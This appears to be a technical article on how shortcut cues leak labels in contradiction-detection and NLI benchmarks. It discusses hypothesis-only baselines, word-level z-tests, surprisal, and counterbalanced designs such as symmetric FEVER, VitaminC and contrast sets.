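| Test statements by | Label correct | Trained on SNLI workers | Trained on Llama 2 | Trained on Mistral | Trained on GPT-4 |
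|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI workers | 93% | 72% | 58% | 51% | 65% |
| Llama 2 | 90% | 70% | 91% | 77% | 73% |
| Mistral | 84% | 65% | 70% | 86% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 88% | 81% | 72% | 96% |

Classifiers trained and tested on statements by the same language model scored 86% to 96%, against 72% for the human-written statements. For all three models, the classifier predicted the intended label from the statement alone slightly more often than Proebsting and Poliak, who also read the caption, agreed with that label. GPT-4's statements had the most accurate labels, but their wording also gave away the label the most. Proebsting and Poliak checked 100 of its contradictions and found all of them correct, so checking the labels would not have revealed that the wording gave them away.

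The cues were also much simpler than in the human-written data. Using only the ten most informative words, a basic word-counting classifier scored over 60% on each model's statements, but barely above chance on SNLI. The next table shows why. Its last column is an estimate from the published word counts, which assumes that a statement rarely contains the same word twice.

| Writer | Word | Statements with the word that are contradictions | Contradictions that contain the word |
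|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI workers | sleeping | 84% | about 3% |
| Llama 2 | celebrity | 92% | about 5% |
| Mistral | sitting | 83% | about 27% |
| GPT-4 | swimming | 92% | about 34% |

The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training statements that GPT-4 wrote. GPT-4 contradicted a caption about two women hiking in the wilderness with "Two women are swimming in a pool". The study gives a similar figure for "sitting on a bench" in Mistral's statements, but that figure is probably too high, because the study's word table has only 8,545 uses of "bench".

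The repetition arises partly because each request to a language model starts afresh, so GPT-4 had no record of the thousands of times it had already placed people at a pool. If one answer is the most likely response to most captions, the model will keep giving it. SNLI's workers could remember what they had just written, and their guidelines asked them not to reuse the same sentence.

The classifiers also worked on statements by other writers. The one trained on the SNLI workers' statements scored 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on new statements by the workers. GPT-4's statements seem to contain many of the same wording patterns as the workers', and to follow them more consistently. GPT-4 did not simply copy SNLI, since its statements shared few words with the human ones for the same captions. But every writer was given the same instructions and examples and wrote about the same kind of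 photo, which may explain some of the transfer. Training a detector on one model's contradictions and testing it on another's therefore does not rule out shortcut cues.

All three language models date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak used a single prompt and did no filtering. A current model told to vary its answers might leak the label much less, but better models do not necessarily leak less, since the most accurate of the three leaked the most. The percentages also don't apply directly to a contradiction-only benchmark, which has two labels instead of three and usually far fewer items for a classifier to learn from.

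### Where the give-away words come from

Negation is the most familiar cue. Writers can quickly make a sentence false by adding "not" or "nobody", so these words appear more often in contradictions. Deleting the contradictions that contain "no" does not solve the problem because, as Gururangan and colleagues point out, "no" would then appear mostly in statements with the other labels and become a cue for those. Verbs such as "refused", "declined" and "avoided" can also negate a statement, and a search for only "not" and "no" will miss them.

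Length and specificity can also give the label away. In SNLI, 60% of the true captions have seven words or fewer, while half of the merely possible ones have nine or more. Workers made true captions by leaving things out or using broader terms, such as "animal" for "dog", and made possible ones by adding a reason or a detail. A contradiction-only set has no merely possible statements, so length may matter less there, but specificity could still be a problem. A writer can safely keep a true statement vague, as in "The clinic was open for several years", but has to name a year to write a false one like "The clinic closed in 2012". If writers usually do this, any exact date will hint at a contradiction.

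Some give-away words come from the examples in the instructions. SNLI's sample captions mentioned animals outdoors and pets sitting on a couch, and "outdoors" and "couch" became give-away words in the workers' captions. In an earlier version of the language-model study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), Proebsting and Poliak found that ten of the three models' 90 top give-away words also appear in the prompt, including "sitting" and "couch" for Mistral's contradictions. Some of the ten, such as "to" and "The", are too common to attribute to the examples. Neither "swimming" nor "pool" is in the prompt, so copying does not explain GPT-4's strongest cue.

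When a program inserts errors into sentences, it can make them ungrammatical. One dataset that Poliak and colleagues tested has false sentences in which a program replaced a single word, producing sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". The statement-only classifier seems to have used such errors as a cue. Of 50 false sentences that it labelled correctly, 20% were grammatical, compared with 68% of 50 that it labelled incorrectly.

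Plausibility is less clearly a fault. In the template dataset, the classifier could label "Experts were sentient" true and "The campaign was sentient" false by using knowledge of the world rather than a quirk of the writing. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different kind of bias. But it is still a problem for a benchmark meant to test comparison with a source, because the classifier did not need the source.

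A benchmark can also leak the label because its stories repeat the same constraints. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 stories, each with a consistent and a contradictory ending. In 40 of the stories, the main character can't swim. The contradictory endings to these stories all contain "swam", and the consistent ones have the character do something else. Among the endings to the other 960 stories, only four contain "swam", and all four are consistent. So 40 of the 44 endings with "swam" are contradictions, and p(contradiction | "swam") is 0.91. The word is ordinary, and each of the 40 contradictions is real. The leak comes from the choice of stories, because very few of them have an ending in which someone who can swim does so.

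One such constraint would affect only 4% of the contradictions, but the effects of several constraints add up. Suppose ten constraints each occur in 50 of the 1,000 stories, and each has a typical word that appears in 45 of the 50 contradictory endings and in five consistent endings across the set. A rule that flags any ending with one of the ten words would catch 450 of the 1,000 contradictions and raise 50 false alarms. Its accuracy would be 70% and its AUROC 0.70, without using the stories. Its F1 would be only 0.60, less than the 0.67 for flagging every ending, so reporting only F1 could hide the leak.

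### Applying the list to ContraTales

In ContraTales, as in the Story Cloze Test, one person writes both endings of each story. In the printed pairs about Sarah and Jack, the two endings also have the same number of words, so a detector can't use length to tell which is which. But despite similar precautions, the Story Cloze endings contained cues to the label.

In the pair where Sarah either "refused" or "ate" the sandwich, the refusal is the consistent ending. If refusals tend to mark consistent endings in other pairs too, the pattern would be the reverse of SNLI's, where negative words mark contradictions. A builder who checked only whether the contradictions had too many negative words would miss it.

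"Ate" is probably a weaker cue, because characters eat in all sorts of stories. "Haircut" could be much stronger, because an ending is unlikely to mention a haircut unless the story is about hair. If the stories about hair are mostly about bald people, nearly every ending that mentions a haircut will be a contradiction. The same would be true of swimming laps if most stories that end at a pool are about people who can't swim.

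The prompt may also have led to repeated constraints. If each request to o4-mini included five stories from the same set of 24, as O'Neill and colleagues describe in their appendix, each story would have appeared in about a fifth of the requests. If o4-mini copied from its examples, as Mistral seems to have done, a few constraints could account for a large share of the dataset. These are guesses from four printed stories and a description of the prompt, but anyone with the full dataset could test them by counting how often "refused", "haircut" and "swam" appear in each kind of ending.

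## Measuring how much a benchmark leaks

A builder with the labelled items can measure how well the wording alone predicts the labels. Four tests are useful: training a classifier on half of each item, counting every word by label, computing the probability a language model assigns to each statement, and testing on items that a different model wrote. These tests detect different kinds of cue, so a benchmark can pass one and fail another.

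### Classifiers that see half of each item

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the standard check in four steps. For a contradiction benchmark, the steps are:

1. Choose which half to keep, the statement or the source.
2. Delete the other half from every training and test item.
3. Train a new classifier on the shortened training items.
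4. Measure its accuracy on the shortened test items.

Step 3 requires training a new detector. An already trained detector may fail on an empty source only because it has never seen one, so its failure is not evidence that the dataset is clean.

Keeping only the statements gives the statement-only baseline, and keeping only the sources gives a source-only one. The source-only baseline matters when the contradictory and faithful statements belong to different documents. If every story appears once with each ending, the openings can't predict the label, so a source-only score clearly above chance would point to a mistake in preparing the data, such as a filter that removed more endings of one kind.

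The result also depends on how the builder splits the items. In the invented set of 1,000 stories with ten repeated constraints, a rule based on ten words such as "swam" was right 70% of the time. With a random split, a classifier could learn the cue "swam" in training and use it in the test. If all the stories about non-swimmers are in the same fold, the word is rare in the training data or predicts the label differently there, and most of the advantage disappears. A split by constraint therefore measures habits that carry over to new constraints, such as ending consistent stories with a refusal, while a random split also measures the effect of the repeated constraints. Detectors and baselines should use the same split, preferably the one by constraint, because a detector trained on a random split can exploit the repeated words too.

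Seeds, the example stories in the generator's prompt, should also be split between training and test data. If stories based on one seed are in both, a classifier can learn the seed's phrasing. Each ContraTales request seems to have combined several seeds, which would make it almost impossible to separate the stories by seed afterwards. A builder can avoid this by reserving some seeds for the test items before generating anything.

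Even without a leak, a baseline will rarely score exactly 50%. On n balanced test items, about 95% of chance results fall within this band:

50% ± 1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

The accuracy band is ±2.2 points for 2,000 items and ±4.8 points for 414, the size of FlawedFictions. The AUROC bands are 0.5 ± 0.025 and 0.5 ± 0.056. A baseline accuracy of 54% would be good evidence of a leak in the larger set but not in the smaller one. The formula assumes that items are independent, but endings that share a constraint are not, so the true band can be wider. Resampling whole constraints instead of single endings gives a better estimate of the band.

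A baseline classifier trained on only a few hundred items may also miss cues that it would have found in a set as large as SNLI.

### Testing every word

A classifier's accuracy can reveal a leak without showing where it is. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a test for single words. They argue that if a task requires understanding language, no word should predict the label on its own. In a balanced benchmark with two labels, every word should therefore occur about equally often with each. If a word occurs in n endings and a share p of them have a particular label, this formula gives the distance from an even split in standard errors:

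z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

Suppose "refused" occurs in 80 endings, of which 68 are consistent. Then p is 0.85, the standard error is 0.0559, and z is 0.35 / 0.0559, or about 6.3.

A dataset contains thousands of words, so a few will reach a z of 3 by chance. Gardner and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. The threshold is a z of about 5 for the 28,000 words in SNLI and an overall error rate of 1%. (SNLI has three labels, so they replaced the even split of 0.5 with one third.) For a story set with 3,000 different words, each tested against both labels, the threshold would be about 4.65.

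The table compares "refused" with two other words, using invented counts for a balanced set of 2,000 endings. The last column gives the accuracy of a rule that assigns one label to every ending with the word and the other label to the rest.

| Word | Endings with the word | Most common label | z | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refused | 80 | consistent, 85% | 6.3 | 52.8% |
| to | 1,200 | consistent, 57% | 4.8 | 58.4% |
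| haircut | 15 | contradiction, 100% | 3.9 | 50.8% |

"Refused" has the highest z, but "to" leaks three times as much because it appears in most of the endings. A ranking by p alone would put "to" last. Gardner and colleagues found this kind of word in SNLI, where "for" and "to" had the highest z for the neutral label. "Haircut" never occurs in a consistent ending, but it misses the threshold because z can't exceed √n. So in a small set, it also helps to test groups of related words, such as all the verbs of refusing.

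Adding more data from the same writer does not dilute these cues. Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer as someone who drafts unbiased items and discards some of them. Suppose that the drafts with "refused" are evenly divided between the labels, and the writer discards a share r of the contradictory ones. For every consistent draft, 1 − r contradictory drafts remain, so:

p = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

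Here, 68 in 80 corresponds to an r of about 0.82. The formula doesn't include the number of endings, so ten times as many would still give a p of about 0.85, but z would rise to about 20. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the outcome is similar, not that people write this way.

They also checked whether such words affect trained models. They gave a model trained on SNLI single words as its entire input, and compared the 50 words with the highest z for each label with the 50 with the lowest. The predicted probability of the label was higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words, by 12.5 points for contradiction, 14.7 for entailment and 7.9 for neutral. For a model trained on RTE, which has about a hundredth of the data, the difference was only 2.2 points for entailment, the one label they report. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

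### Surprisal with and without the source

A statement can also give away its label by being implausible, even if none of its words is unusual. Surprisal measures this. If a language model gives the word w a probability of P(w | C) after the context C, then:

surprisal = −log P(w | C)

With natural logarithms, a word with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.7, and one with probability 0.0001 has a surprisal of 9.2.

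To test a benchmark, the builder averages the surprisal of the words in each statement, with and without the source before it, and computes an AUROC for each version. If the AUROC without the source is clearly above or below 0.5, the consistent and contradictory statements are not equally plausible on their own. In ContraTales, the consistent endings involve odd errands and may well be more surprising than the contradictory ones. The test needs no training data, so it suits small benchmarks.

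In *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026) used surprisal to detect contradictions, not to find leaks. They computed surprisal with four language models of three to four billion parameters and averaged it over the content words of the hypothesis. In the main experiment, they put each pair of sentences into the frame "Since …, therefore …". The AUROC was 0.67 to 0.70 on SNLI, 0.56 to 0.87 on simple sentences about who is in which room, and 0.98 to 1.00 on facts from Wikidata.

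The facts show why the statement-alone version is necessary. In one item, the source gives Valletta as the capital of Malta and the statement gives Brasília. Without the source, "Brasília" had a surprisal of 18.1, compared with 0.16 for "Valletta". Qwen3-4B had already learned the capitals, so it could separate true statements from false ones with high accuracy using the statements alone.

Shi and colleagues then swapped the two sentences of each pair, so that the source was false in the contradictory pairs and the statement was always true. Accuracy fell most for the statements alone and for sentences placed one after the other. They attribute the fall to the model's knowledge interfering with its use of the source. The fall for the statements alone has a simpler explanation. After the swap, each statement occurs once as a contradiction and once as a faithful statement, so no method that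 sees only the statement can do better than 50%.

The paper doesn't report the statement-alone version for SNLI, so some of the AUROC of 0.67 to 0.70 may come from the wording. It found that length was no better than chance and concluded that superficial cues do not explain the correlation, but length is only one of the cues in SNLI's wording.

Surprisal after the source is also a poor detector of contradictions that reuse the source's words, because a language model tends to assign low surprisal to words already in its context. After "John is not in the kitchen", a Llama model gave "kitchen" the third-lowest surprisal as the last word of "John is in the kitchen". Poor detection by this measure therefore doesn't indicate that a benchmark is faulty.

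### Testing on a second generator's items

If two language models write items from the same instructions, the builder can train on one model's items and test on the other's. The result is easier to interpret if the builder runs both a statement-only baseline and a detector.

| Baseline on the new generator's items | Detector on the new generator's items | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| At chance | Keeps its score | The detector does not depend on the first generator's wording |
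| At chance | Loses much of its score | The detector used that wording, or the new items are harder |
| Above chance | Keeps its score | The generators share cues, so the test is inconclusive |

The case in the last row is a real possibility, since a classifier trained on statements written by SNLI's workers did even better on statements written by GPT-4. So the builder should check whether the baseline transfers before running a detector.

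This test is the machine equivalent of the older practice of testing a model on examples from annotators who wrote none of its training data. Those annotators' writing lacks the habits that the model may have learned. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of judges that look for the mistake in an AI agent's work, notes that researchers often use such examples to test for reliance on cues.

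Held-out items from the same generator are not enough, because they share its patterns. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, found a similar problem in benchmarks for AI agents. They studied programs that automatically improve an agent's harness, the software that manages a model's tools and memory. One program raised the score on 21 held-out programming tasks by 8.6 points. The gain fell to 3.8 points when the researchers changed the formatting of the task descriptions and the order of fields in the tools' output, although the tasks were the same.

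### A text-only control for 22 detectors

Most papers on hallucination detectors don't report any of these tests. *PARALLAX*, a preprint by Khizar Hussain and Murat Kantarcioglu from May 2026, compares detectors with a text-only control. It covers 22 detection methods, 12 open models and six datasets, although it uses all 22 methods with only one model, Llama-3.3-70B.

Four of the datasets come with ready-made right and wrong answers, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that both appear in the prompt. In the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, they describe the answers as freely generated and labelled afterwards. Their control measures how similar two answers are in wording:

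s = cos(tfidf(hallucinated answer), tfidf(reference answer))

TF-IDF represents a text as a list of word counts, with more weight on rare words. The control uses no model activations, so it can't detect a model's uncertainty. A detector's result is flagged as a probable artifact if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's on the same dataset. This margin is about twice the scores' typical uncertainty of 0.024.

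The table gives AUROCs for the control and two linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B. SAPLMA reads the activations of one layer at the last token. DRIFT averages the activations over the answer and uses the differences between four upper layers.

| Dataset | Answers | Text control | DRIFT | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | ready-made | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Legal questions | ready-made | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
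| MedHallu | ready-made | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | ready-made | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| HaluBench | freely generated | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | freely generated | – | 0.47 | 0.46 |

On HaluEval, the control does slightly better than DRIFT. Hussain and Kantarcioglu then reran DRIFT on HaluEval with answers the model generated freely. DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62, and they conclude that most of the original score was an artifact. Some of it surely was, but the new answers also contained different errors, which may have been harder to detect for other reasons.

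A strong cue in the data does not mean that every detector uses it. On HaluEval, 15 of the 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.58, even though comparing the wording of the answers alone scored 0.98.

The preprint's definition of the control is incomplete, and it reports some results inconsistently. The formula gives one number for each pair of answers, but an AUROC needs a score for each answer. The control scores about 0.50 on the freely generated datasets in a figure, but 0.77 on HaluBench in the main table. If the table is right, HaluBench leaks too, and DRIFT's lead over the control there is 0.14, not 0.41. According to the text, every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but a method based on the variance of activations scores 0.78 in the table. DRIFT's score on HaluEval is within 0.05 of the control's but isn't flagged. Its score on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main table and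 0.89 in another.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's claim that activation-based detectors fail on RAGTruth also conflicts with the strong results Rathmayr and colleagues got there with probes. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 RAGTruth items in total, far fewer than Rathmayr and colleagues had for training, which may explain much of the difference. Reporting a text-only control next to every detector is sound, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu's numbers are weak evidence about particular detectors until someone reproduces them.

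For a contradiction benchmark, a trained statement-only baseline is a better control than this similarity score. It doesn't need a reference answer, and it can learn any regularity in the wording, not just similarity to the correct answer.

### Cues that appear only when both halves are present

A dataset can contain shortcut cues even when a statement-only baseline scores at chance. Feng and colleagues showed this by building two datasets with obvious cues that such a baseline can't detect. In the first, they made three copies of each SNLI pair, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the label word, such as "Contradiction". The hypothesis is the same in all three copies, so a hypothesis-only classifier scores at chance, while a classifier given the premise can read the label from it.

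A premise-only baseline would catch that trick, so their second dataset divides the cue between the two sentences. They added one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and another to the hypothesis (B, D or F). The combination determines the label:

| Premise | Hypothesis with B | Hypothesis with D | Hypothesis with F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
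| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every code word occurs once with each label, so neither sentence alone predicts the label. A classifier given both can reach 100% accuracy without using the meaning of the original sentences.

They then looked for a similar cue in the real SNLI. A hypothesis-only classifier was right 70.1% of the time. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised its accuracy to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had got wrong. One premise describes a boy smiling at the camera, and the hypothesis is that he is crying. The hypothesis-only classifier called this entailment, but with the word "camera" added, it correctly called it a contradiction, apparently because the training data contained other smiling children and cameras. A person who saw only "camera" would have no reason to think that the boy wasn't crying.

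A builder can run the same test on stories, but the extra word should come from the middle of the story, where it has nothing to do with the constraint. Adding "bald" to an ending about a haircut would supply the constraint itself, so a better score wouldn't indicate a leak.

Word overlap is another cue that can be detected only by comparing the source with the statement. Two of the printed items suggest that the consistent endings in ContraTales repeat more of the story's nouns than the contradictory ones do. If that pattern holds across the benchmark, a classifier trained on counts of shared words would find it, but a statement-only or source-only baseline would not. Feng and colleagues point out that nobody can list every possible cue in advance, so passing these tests rules out only the cues they cover.

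### Does the detector use the cue?

A high statement-only score shows that a detector could ignore the source, but not that it does. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this on a RoBERTa language model they had trained on SNLI. The model was right 91% of the time with the premise and hypothesis, and 70% with the hypothesis alone.

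One study took SNLI items that a hypothesis-only classifier or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise, but not the hypothesis, so that the correct label changed. In one item, a girl walks an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert is a contradiction. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the same hypothesis is true. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer.

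RoBERTa usually changed its answer when an edit changed the label. It got 76% to 90% of the edited items right for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% for changes from neutral to entailment, although the paper describes its accuracy as consistently above 70%. With 50 items for each change, these figures could be off by about 12 points, which is too little to explain the gap between 42% and 70%. A word-counting model that saw both sentences got only 16% of the edited SNLI items right, so the edits had not introduced easy new cues. RoBERTa got about 75% right on a second set of 300 items from a related task.

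Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning sign but does not prove that a model given the full input ignores the premise. RoBERTa clearly used the premise, but it averaged about 73% on the edited items, well below its usual 91%. Some of the gap may come from ambiguous edits, since the two annotators did not always agree, and some from the original cues. RoBERTa was also trained on half a million pairs, and a probe trained on a small story set may depend much more on the wording.

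Without any new items, a builder can compare a detector's errors with the baseline's. *Auditing Failure Attribution* uses a simple identity for this:

detector accuracy − baseline accuracy = gains − losses

Gains are the share of items that only the detector gets right, and losses are the share that only the baseline gets right. Suppose the baseline is right on 65% of the items and the detector on 75%. If the detector has gains of 10 points and no losses, it is right on all the items whose wording gives away the label but only 29% of the others, which suggests that it relies on the wording. If it has gains of 25 points and losses of 15, it is right on 77% of the items whose wording gives away the label and 71% of the others, so its accuracy hardly depends on the wording cue. The overall scores are the same in both cases, so papers should report gains and losses separately.

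Editing individual items gives more direct evidence. *Auditing Failure Attribution* moves a cue while leaving the error in place, so only the cue can explain a change in the judge's answer. Srikanth and Rudinger instead change the facts and keep the wording.

Both edits would work on Jack's story. If the opening gives him long hair instead of making him bald, his trip to the barber for a haircut no longer contradicts anything, and a good detector's score for the ending should fall. A detector that has learned to associate "haircut" with contradictions would fail this test. If Jack stays bald but the ending becomes "Jack refused the scalp oil and asked the barber for a haircut", the contradiction remains, so the score should stay high even though "refused" may be typical of consistent endings. A detector that has learned to treat "refused" as a sign of consistency would fail this second test.

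## Arranging items so that no single cue predicts the label

Editing a cue in individual items can show whether a detector relies on it, but only if someone already suspects that cue. A builder can instead counterbalance the whole set, so that every source and every ending occurs equally often with each label. Then neither the source nor the ending alone predicts the label, whatever cues they contain.

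The smallest counterbalanced set combines two sources and two endings into four items:

| Source | "Daniel swam two lengths." | "Daniel, who could not swim, stayed in the shallow end." |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel never learned to swim. | contradiction | consistent |
| Daniel swims every morning. | consistent | contradiction |

ContraTales already has half of this arrangement, since each opening comes with both kinds of ending. But each ending comes with only one opening, so it has only one label. Completing the sets would require writing a second opening for each story that swaps the two endings' labels.

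### Why a rule that reads one part scores exactly half

Each ending in the table occurs in two items, one of them a contradiction. The same is true of each source, so:

P(contradiction | ending) = P(contradiction | source) = 1/2

A rule that reads only the ending gives the same answer to both items that share an ending, so it is right on one and wrong on the other. Its accuracy over any number of complete sets is therefore exactly 50%. Its AUROC is also exactly 0.5, because the contradictions and the consistent items contain the same endings and get the same scores. The same is true of a rule that reads only the source.

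The proof makes no assumptions about what cues the rule uses, so it covers "haircut", "refused", sentence length, implausible errands and cues that nobody has thought of. The endings may still contain many telltale words that come from the writer's habits, but those words no longer predict the label within the set.

The guarantee depends on keeping the sets whole. If a reviewer rejects one of the four items, the builder has to drop or repair the whole set, because otherwise one ending would be left with a single label. All four items also belong on the same side of the train/test split. Otherwise, a classifier that learned in training that "Daniel swam two lengths" is a contradiction would tend to repeat that answer in the test, where the same ending is consistent. A statement-only baseline that scores well below 50% is a sign that sets were split between training and test.

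### Cues in the combination of source and ending

A rule that looks at both the source and the ending can still label all four items in the Daniel set correctly without any understanding of the text. One source contains "never" and one ending contains "not". An item is a contradiction if only one of its two parts has a negative word, and consistent otherwise. Similarly, the code words that Feng and colleagues planted in SNLI revealed the label only in combination.

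Paraphrases can break the rule, so the next table adds one source that denies Daniel's ability without a negative word and another that affirms it with "never".

| Source | With "swam two lengths" | With "could not swim" | Negative-word rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel never learned to swim. | contradiction | consistent | right on both |
| Swimming is a skill that Daniel lacks. | contradiction | consistent | wrong on both |
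| Daniel swims every morning. | consistent | contradiction | right on both |
| Daniel never misses his morning swim. | consistent | contradiction | wrong on both |

The rule now gets four of the eight items right. A rule with a longer list of negative words that included "lacks" would get six, so the paraphrases need to vary from set to set. In general, if g is a feature of the source and h a feature of the ending, the builder wants:

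P(contradiction | g(source), h(ending)) = 1/2

for every combination of values. Two yes-or-no features have four combinations, and each additional feature doubles the number, so ten features have 1,024. Unlike the guarantee for single parts, this one covers only the features that the builder has thought of.

Distractor facts guard against a rule that finds the right words but attaches them to the wrong person. One version of the story could say that Daniel swims in the mornings and his sister Ruth never learned to swim, and the other could make Ruth the swimmer and Daniel the one who never learned. The two versions then differ only in which name goes with which fact about swimming.

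It also helps to include stories that later lift a constraint. For example, Daniel never learned to swim as a child, but he takes lessons in spring and crosses the pool easily by June. The ending "Daniel swam two lengths" is then consistent, but a detector that compares it only with the first sentence will wrongly flag it. The set also needs stories in which Daniel takes lessons and gives up, so that "lessons" together with "swam" doesn't predict consistency.

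### Peanuts and shellfish

It might seem easier to exchange the constraints of two unrelated stories than to write opposite versions of one. The result can be balanced and still useless:

| Source | "Sarah ate a peanut butter sandwich." | "Sarah ate a plate of prawns." |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah is allergic to peanuts. | contradiction | consistent |
| Sarah is allergic to shellfish. | consistent | contradiction |

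Every source and every ending occurs once with each label, so the proof still holds. But the source and ending share a topic only in the contradictory pairs, so a detector based on embedding similarity could get all four right by flagging the most similar pairs. In the Daniel set, all four pairs are about swimming, so topic doesn't predict the label. Sarah's second source should therefore also be about peanuts. For example, it could say that she eats peanut butter every day.

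Real datasets contain cues of this kind. Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021), in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier on MultiNLI pairs after masking every token that the two sentences did not share. It still chose the correct label out of three 56% of the time.

### Symmetric FEVER

The Daniel design has a precedent in fact-checking. FEVER is a dataset that pairs claims with sentences from Wikipedia, which may support a claim, refute it or leave it open. Its annotators made false claims by altering true ones, often with phrases such as "did not" and "failed to". Of the training claims containing "refused to", 87% were refuted. A classifier given only the claims was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that, on just the supported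 and refuted claims, accuracy was 79% for a model that reads the claim alone and 92% for one that also reads the evidence.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, turned 239 FEVER pairs into sets of four, making a test of 956 pairs. For the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and a matching Wikipedia sentence, they wrote a new claim and a new evidence sentence that both call him American. Pairing each claim with each evidence sentence gave two supported and two refuted pairs. Two people relabelled 285 of the 956 pairs and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time.

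Models trained on FEVER did badly on the new pairs. BERT fell from 86% on ordinary FEVER items to 58%, and NSMN, then the leading FEVER system, fell from 82% to 59%. These scores are slightly further above chance than they look. NSMN had labelled all the original pairs correctly, and a claim-only rule that gets an original pair right will get exactly one of the three new pairs right. If the scores cover all three, such a rule would score 33%, not 50%. Some of the new evidence is also false, such as a sentence saying that Aristotle never visited Athens, so what BERT had learned from Wikipedia may have lowered its score.

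The sets still contain cues in the combination of claim and evidence. In the Tim Roth set, the claim in each refuted pair names a nationality that is missing from the evidence, so counting the claim words absent from the evidence would be enough to predict the label. Whether each sentence is original or new could also predict it. In a set that began with a refuted pair, pairs of two original or two new sentences are always refuted, and mixed pairs are supported. The pattern is reversed in a set that began with a supported pair. Because 140 of the 239 original pairs were refuted, a program that could recognise the new sentences would score 58.6% by assuming that every set began with a refuted pair. Starting with equal numbers of refuted and supported pairs would have reduced this to 50%.

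### VitaminC

If a source has changed over time, its old and new versions can provide the conflicting evidence, so nobody has to write false evidence. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, used revisions of Wikipedia articles. When an editor changed the number of Prius cars sold from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, annotators wrote one claim that fewer than 5 million had been sold and another that more than 5 million had. The old sentence supports the first claim and refutes the second, while the new sentence does the opposite.

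Annotators examined 304,671 revised sentences and found a factual change in 35% of them. The resulting VitaminC dataset has 325,724 pairs from real revisions and 163,180 from sentences that annotators altered themselves. Some real revisions only add or remove a fact, so they do not form perfect sets of four. In those cases, one version supports the claim and the other neither supports nor refutes it.

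A claim-only classifier scored 50% on VitaminC's real revisions. This score follows from the design, since each claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that doesn't, so it doesn't show that the claims are free of give-away words. In a smaller benchmark made from single claim-evidence pairs, such words could predict the label again.

Schuster and colleagues also tried to limit cues in the combination of claim and evidence. They told annotators not to copy exact phrases and values, so a claim might give "more than 400" cases when the evidence gives 444. Supported claims still shared slightly more two-word sequences with the evidence than refuted ones did. About half of the claims from real revisions concern quantities, so VitaminC is a better test of comparing numbers than of the everyday inferences in ContraTales.

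A model trained only on FEVER changed its answer in 56% of cases when new evidence changed the label. Adding VitaminC to its training raised this to 86%. So counterbalanced items are useful for training a detector as well as testing it. The builder then needs other items to find out which of the combined cues the detector has learned.

### Contrast sets and scoring all four items together

A builder who already has a test set can add edited copies of its items that have the opposite label. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues had experts make small edits to items from ten datasets, usually so that the correct answer changed. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes. They call an original item and its edited versions a contrast set, and a model passes only if it gets every item in the set right.

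The table gives results for the four datasets where a model chose between two labels. The set size includes the original item.

| Task | Average set size | Accuracy, original items | Accuracy, edited items | Complete sets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence true of two photos? | 3.1 | 76% | 61% | 30% |
| Is a film review positive? | 2 | 94% | 84% | 78% |
| Is an argument for or against a claim? | 2 | 90% | 86% | 79% |
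| Yes/no questions about a passage | 5.8 | 86% | 71% | 59% |

People did almost as well on the edited film reviews (93.9%) as on the originals (94.3%), so the edits had not just made the reviews confusing. On a reading task that requires working out who a passage refers to, people's scores fell from 95% to 88%, so some of the models' loss there may come from harder or less clear items.

Contrast sets don't have to be fully crossed. If the experts edit only the source, the statement occurs with both labels, but each source occurs with only one. If every edit made the statement false, a detector could score well by recognising edited text.

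With four crossed items, scoring by complete set separates detectors that have the same accuracy on single items:

| How the detector behaves | Single items right | Complete sets right |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the ending | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 6.25% |
| Gets 75% right, with independent errors | 75% | 32% |
| Solves half of the sets and reads only the ending in the rest | 75% | 50% |

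The 6.25% is (1/2)⁴ and the 32% is 0.75⁴. Label errors also lower scores more under this scoring. If 2% of labels were wrong, independently, a perfect detector would complete only 92% of the sets.

Detectors that output a score need a threshold, and a poorly chosen one would make them fail sets that they rank correctly. Comparing each ending's scores with the two sources avoids the need for a threshold. The detector passes a set if both endings get a higher score with the source that they contradict. A detector that scores at random would pass 25% of sets, and one that ignores the source would pass none, because its two scores for an ending are always equal.

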